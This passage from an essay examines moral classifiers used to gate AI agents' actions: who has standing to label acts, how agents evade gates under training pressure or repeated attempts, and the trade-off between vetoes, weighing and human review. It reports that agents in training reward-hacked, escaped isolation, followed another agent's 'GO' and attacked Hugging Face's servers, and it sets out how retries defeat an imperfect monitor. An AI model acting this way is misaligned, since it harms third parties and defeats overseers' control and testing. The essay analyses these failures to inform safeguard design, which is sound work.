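It isn't clear why annotators would have authority over people they have never met. Talat and colleagues point out that once Delphi is trained, the crowd workers can't control its new verdicts and don't know what they are. A worker who wrote that it is rude to run a blender at 5am did not agree to help decide what a stranger's software may do.

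For some acts, one party's permission also matters more than any number of opinions. Hugging Face could have invited OpenAI's agents to attack its servers, as companies often hire specialists to find weaknesses. Neither OpenAI nor a majority of annotators could have given that permission on Hugging Face's behalf.

A company can reply that annotators only supply evidence and that the company decides what its own product will do, much as a newspaper decides which letters to print. This is a good reply if users can easily go elsewhere. It is much weaker if a benefits office uses the system to process claims, because claimants cannot go to another office. They have a better case than users who can leave for a say in the rules, or at least for a way to challenge the result.

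### The label stays informative under pressure

In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. The usual modern version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If a school rewards teachers for high exam marks, for example, they may teach little except how to pass the exam.

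Suppose there are 100 dishonest shortcuts to finishing a task, and a classifier catches 99 of them. If training rewards an agent for finishing and penalises only the acts the classifier flags, the agent can learn to use the remaining shortcut every time. A classifier's accuracy on a typical collection of acts therefore doesn't show how accurate it will be on the acts a trained agent chooses.

OpenAI found something similar during one of the training runs behind the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident. Complex forms of cheating, such as searching for hidden files, became more common, and the training reinforced them. Most of the agents involved had already found the correct answer by cheating, but believed the grading software also checked how they had found it. Many therefore kept attacking Hugging Face to satisfy a check that OpenAI's version of the software didn't make.

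Pressure can also build up without any training, if an agent can keep trying. Suppose a gate misses a share *q* of wrong acts, and that its verdicts on different attempts are independent. The probability that at least one of *k* attempts gets through is

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ.

If *q* is 17%, the miss rate that Anthropic measured for overreaching actions, the probability that at least one attempt gets through is 43% after three attempts and 84% after ten. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which real attempts aren't. An agent that only makes trivial wording changes may succeed less often, but one that learns from the reason for each block could succeed more often.

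Developers can limit the damage by keeping the gate's classifier out of training, so that the agent never learns what it misses, and by restricting the number of attempts. Claude Code, for example, stops after three blocks in a row. Developers should also be cautious about tests on old records. OpenAI's automatic reviewer wasn't running when the agents at Hugging Face acted, so they weren't trying to get past it. It might catch fewer of the actions of agents that had learned to avoid it.

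### Someone answers for the verdict

If a chatbot wrongly refuses to explain the injector, the woman may want to know who is responsible. The annotators never saw her question. The guard's developers can say they only trained it on a policy, and the company running the chatbot can say it bought a standard product. Talat and colleagues make this complaint about Delphi, whose verdicts seem to come from the public but belong to no particular person or organisation. They note that European data protection law lets people challenge some automated decisions that affect them, but doubt this would be easy if a system like Delphi were built into a machine.

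A classifier doesn't have to answer for a refusal, because the company that chose to use it can. But the company has to be organised well enough to do so. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July didn't know about the board. The company says it is now writing clearer rules about who must respond and who can stop a run.

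Outsiders also need to be able to check OpenAI's account. Two people from METR, a research nonprofit, and a contractor from Redwood Research produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That leaves out the training runs in May and June, when agents first used the message board. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had called for wider access after such incidents, including permission to run the models and analyse their training data.

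Even willing investigators may struggle. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, because manual analysis would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available. They didn't notice the model lying, but weren't confident they would have.

### A veto, a reason or a request for review

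Developers can treat a positive label as one reason against an act, and weigh it against the benefits of acting and the drawbacks of refusing. They can also use the label to flag the act for a person to review. Both uses require fewer of these assumptions than a rule that blocks every act with a positive label.

| Assumption | Veto | One reason among several | Prompt for review |
|---|---|---|---|
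| The description contains what matters | Needed | Needed less, if other evidence fills the gaps | Not needed, if the reviewer can find out more |
| Judgements about texts transfer to acts | Needed | Needed to some degree | Needed to some degree |
| Not acting is safe | Needed | Not needed | Needed only during the wait |
| Wrongness can be judged one act at a time | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
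| Annotators have standing | Needed | Not needed, but whoever sets the weights needs it | Not needed, but the reviewer needs it |
| The label stays informative under pressure | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Someone answers for the verdict | Needed | Needed | Needed, and the reviewer can share the responsibility |

Blocking, weighing and review all need a label that stays informative even when an agent learns to avoid positive labels, because otherwise the agent escapes all three. Review also helps only with acts that the classifier flags, so the landlord's courteous letter would probably never reach a reviewer.

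Obeying a label can work better than weighing it. In the Jiminy Cricket games, the agent that weighed the classifier's raw score behaved worse than the one that treated a positive label as a veto. Weighing also requires someone to decide how much each reason counts, a moral judgement that the labels don't provide.

Review depends on an attentive reviewer, and people who approve nearly every request probably aren't very attentive. Review makes the most sense for a small number of serious acts that can wait. The woman with the injector can't wait, so a good answer prepared in advance would help her more than a careful reviewer would.

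### The case for a crude filter

A company might accept all these objections and still prefer a veto, because the alternative is to trust an agent's own moral reasoning, which could be worse. Someone trying to stop drinking may do better with the rule "never" than by deciding each evening whether to drink, since he will be good at finding reasons for an exception. The agent that accepted another agent's "GO" had already stated the right objection to the attack and then dropped it. A rule against contacting outside computers would still have applied after the agent dropped its objection.

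Talat and colleagues compare safety measures in AI to seat belts, which protect people without understanding ethics. A filter defended on these grounds only needs to produce better results than the alternatives, which a company can test, even if its labels don't track wrongness. OpenAI reports that adding the software and standing instructions from ordinary ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the hacking test by a factor of more than 100.

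This argument is strong for simple limits on what an agent can reach, but weaker for learned classifiers, which can be crude without being predictable. Delphi's different verdicts on drumming at 12:15 and 12:30 would be hard to plan around.

Simple limits can also fail. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents, and they got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws. At that point only the agents' own judgement could have stopped them, and sometimes it did. One agent called what others were doing "clearly unethical" and declined to take part. A company that relied entirely on filters and did not try to train good judgement would have had no such refusals.

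### Agents that respond to reasons

Baum and colleagues propose something between a crude filter and unrestricted moral reasoning. Their agent has a list of explicit rules, each linking a fact to a kind of action, and a ranking of the rules. The bridge needs two rules:

person on the bridge → wait

person drowning → rescue

If the two conflict, the agent follows the one with the higher rank. If neither ranks higher, it picks one at random. The agent then removes every action that doesn't fit the chosen rules and chooses the most efficient of the remaining actions.

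The agent learns its rules from criticism. Suppose it follows one of its rules and waits while someone drowns. A person acting as its judge tells it that it should have rescued her because she was drowning. The agent adds a rule to rescue someone who is drowning, if it doesn't already have one, and ranks it above the rule it followed. Unlike "It's wrong", this feedback includes the reason, so the agent can apply it to later cases where someone is drowning.

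This approach addresses two of the problems with a simple veto. Failing to rescue someone breaks a rule, so doing nothing isn't automatically safe, and the ranking settles conflicts between duties. Critics can also point to the exact ranking they reject, which they couldn't do with a score of 0.9. For example, Baum and colleagues rank rescue above waiting, so the robot crosses the bridge and knocks the second person into the water. Someone who thinks doing harm is worse than allowing it could object to that ranking, though the robot may have time to pull out both people.

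The proposal has large gaps. Baum and colleagues did not test it, and they gave the agent the morally relevant facts and the steps that count as waiting or rescuing. They also left open what to do when judges contradict one another. Because one correction changes the ranking for all similar cases, the judge needs standing at least as much as annotators do.

Jahn and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, developed the idea into an architecture called GRACE and mention two early implementations. One module determines which kinds of action are permissible, a second chooses among them, and a guard checks the result. Their example is a therapy assistant. If a patient tells it that he may hurt himself tonight and asks it to keep this secret, a rule about confidentiality may conflict with a rule about protecting him. GRACE's "moral advisor", which could be a user, an expert committee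 or the outcome of a public process, can then say which rule should prevail and why.

Someone still has to decide whether a reply counts as "assessing the risk of self-harm", which Jahn and colleagues acknowledge isn't trivial. A classifier trained on annotators' labels could make that decision. The annotators would then answer a narrower question, such as whether the assistant asked the man if he was safe, and a clinician could challenge the rule without disputing their labels.
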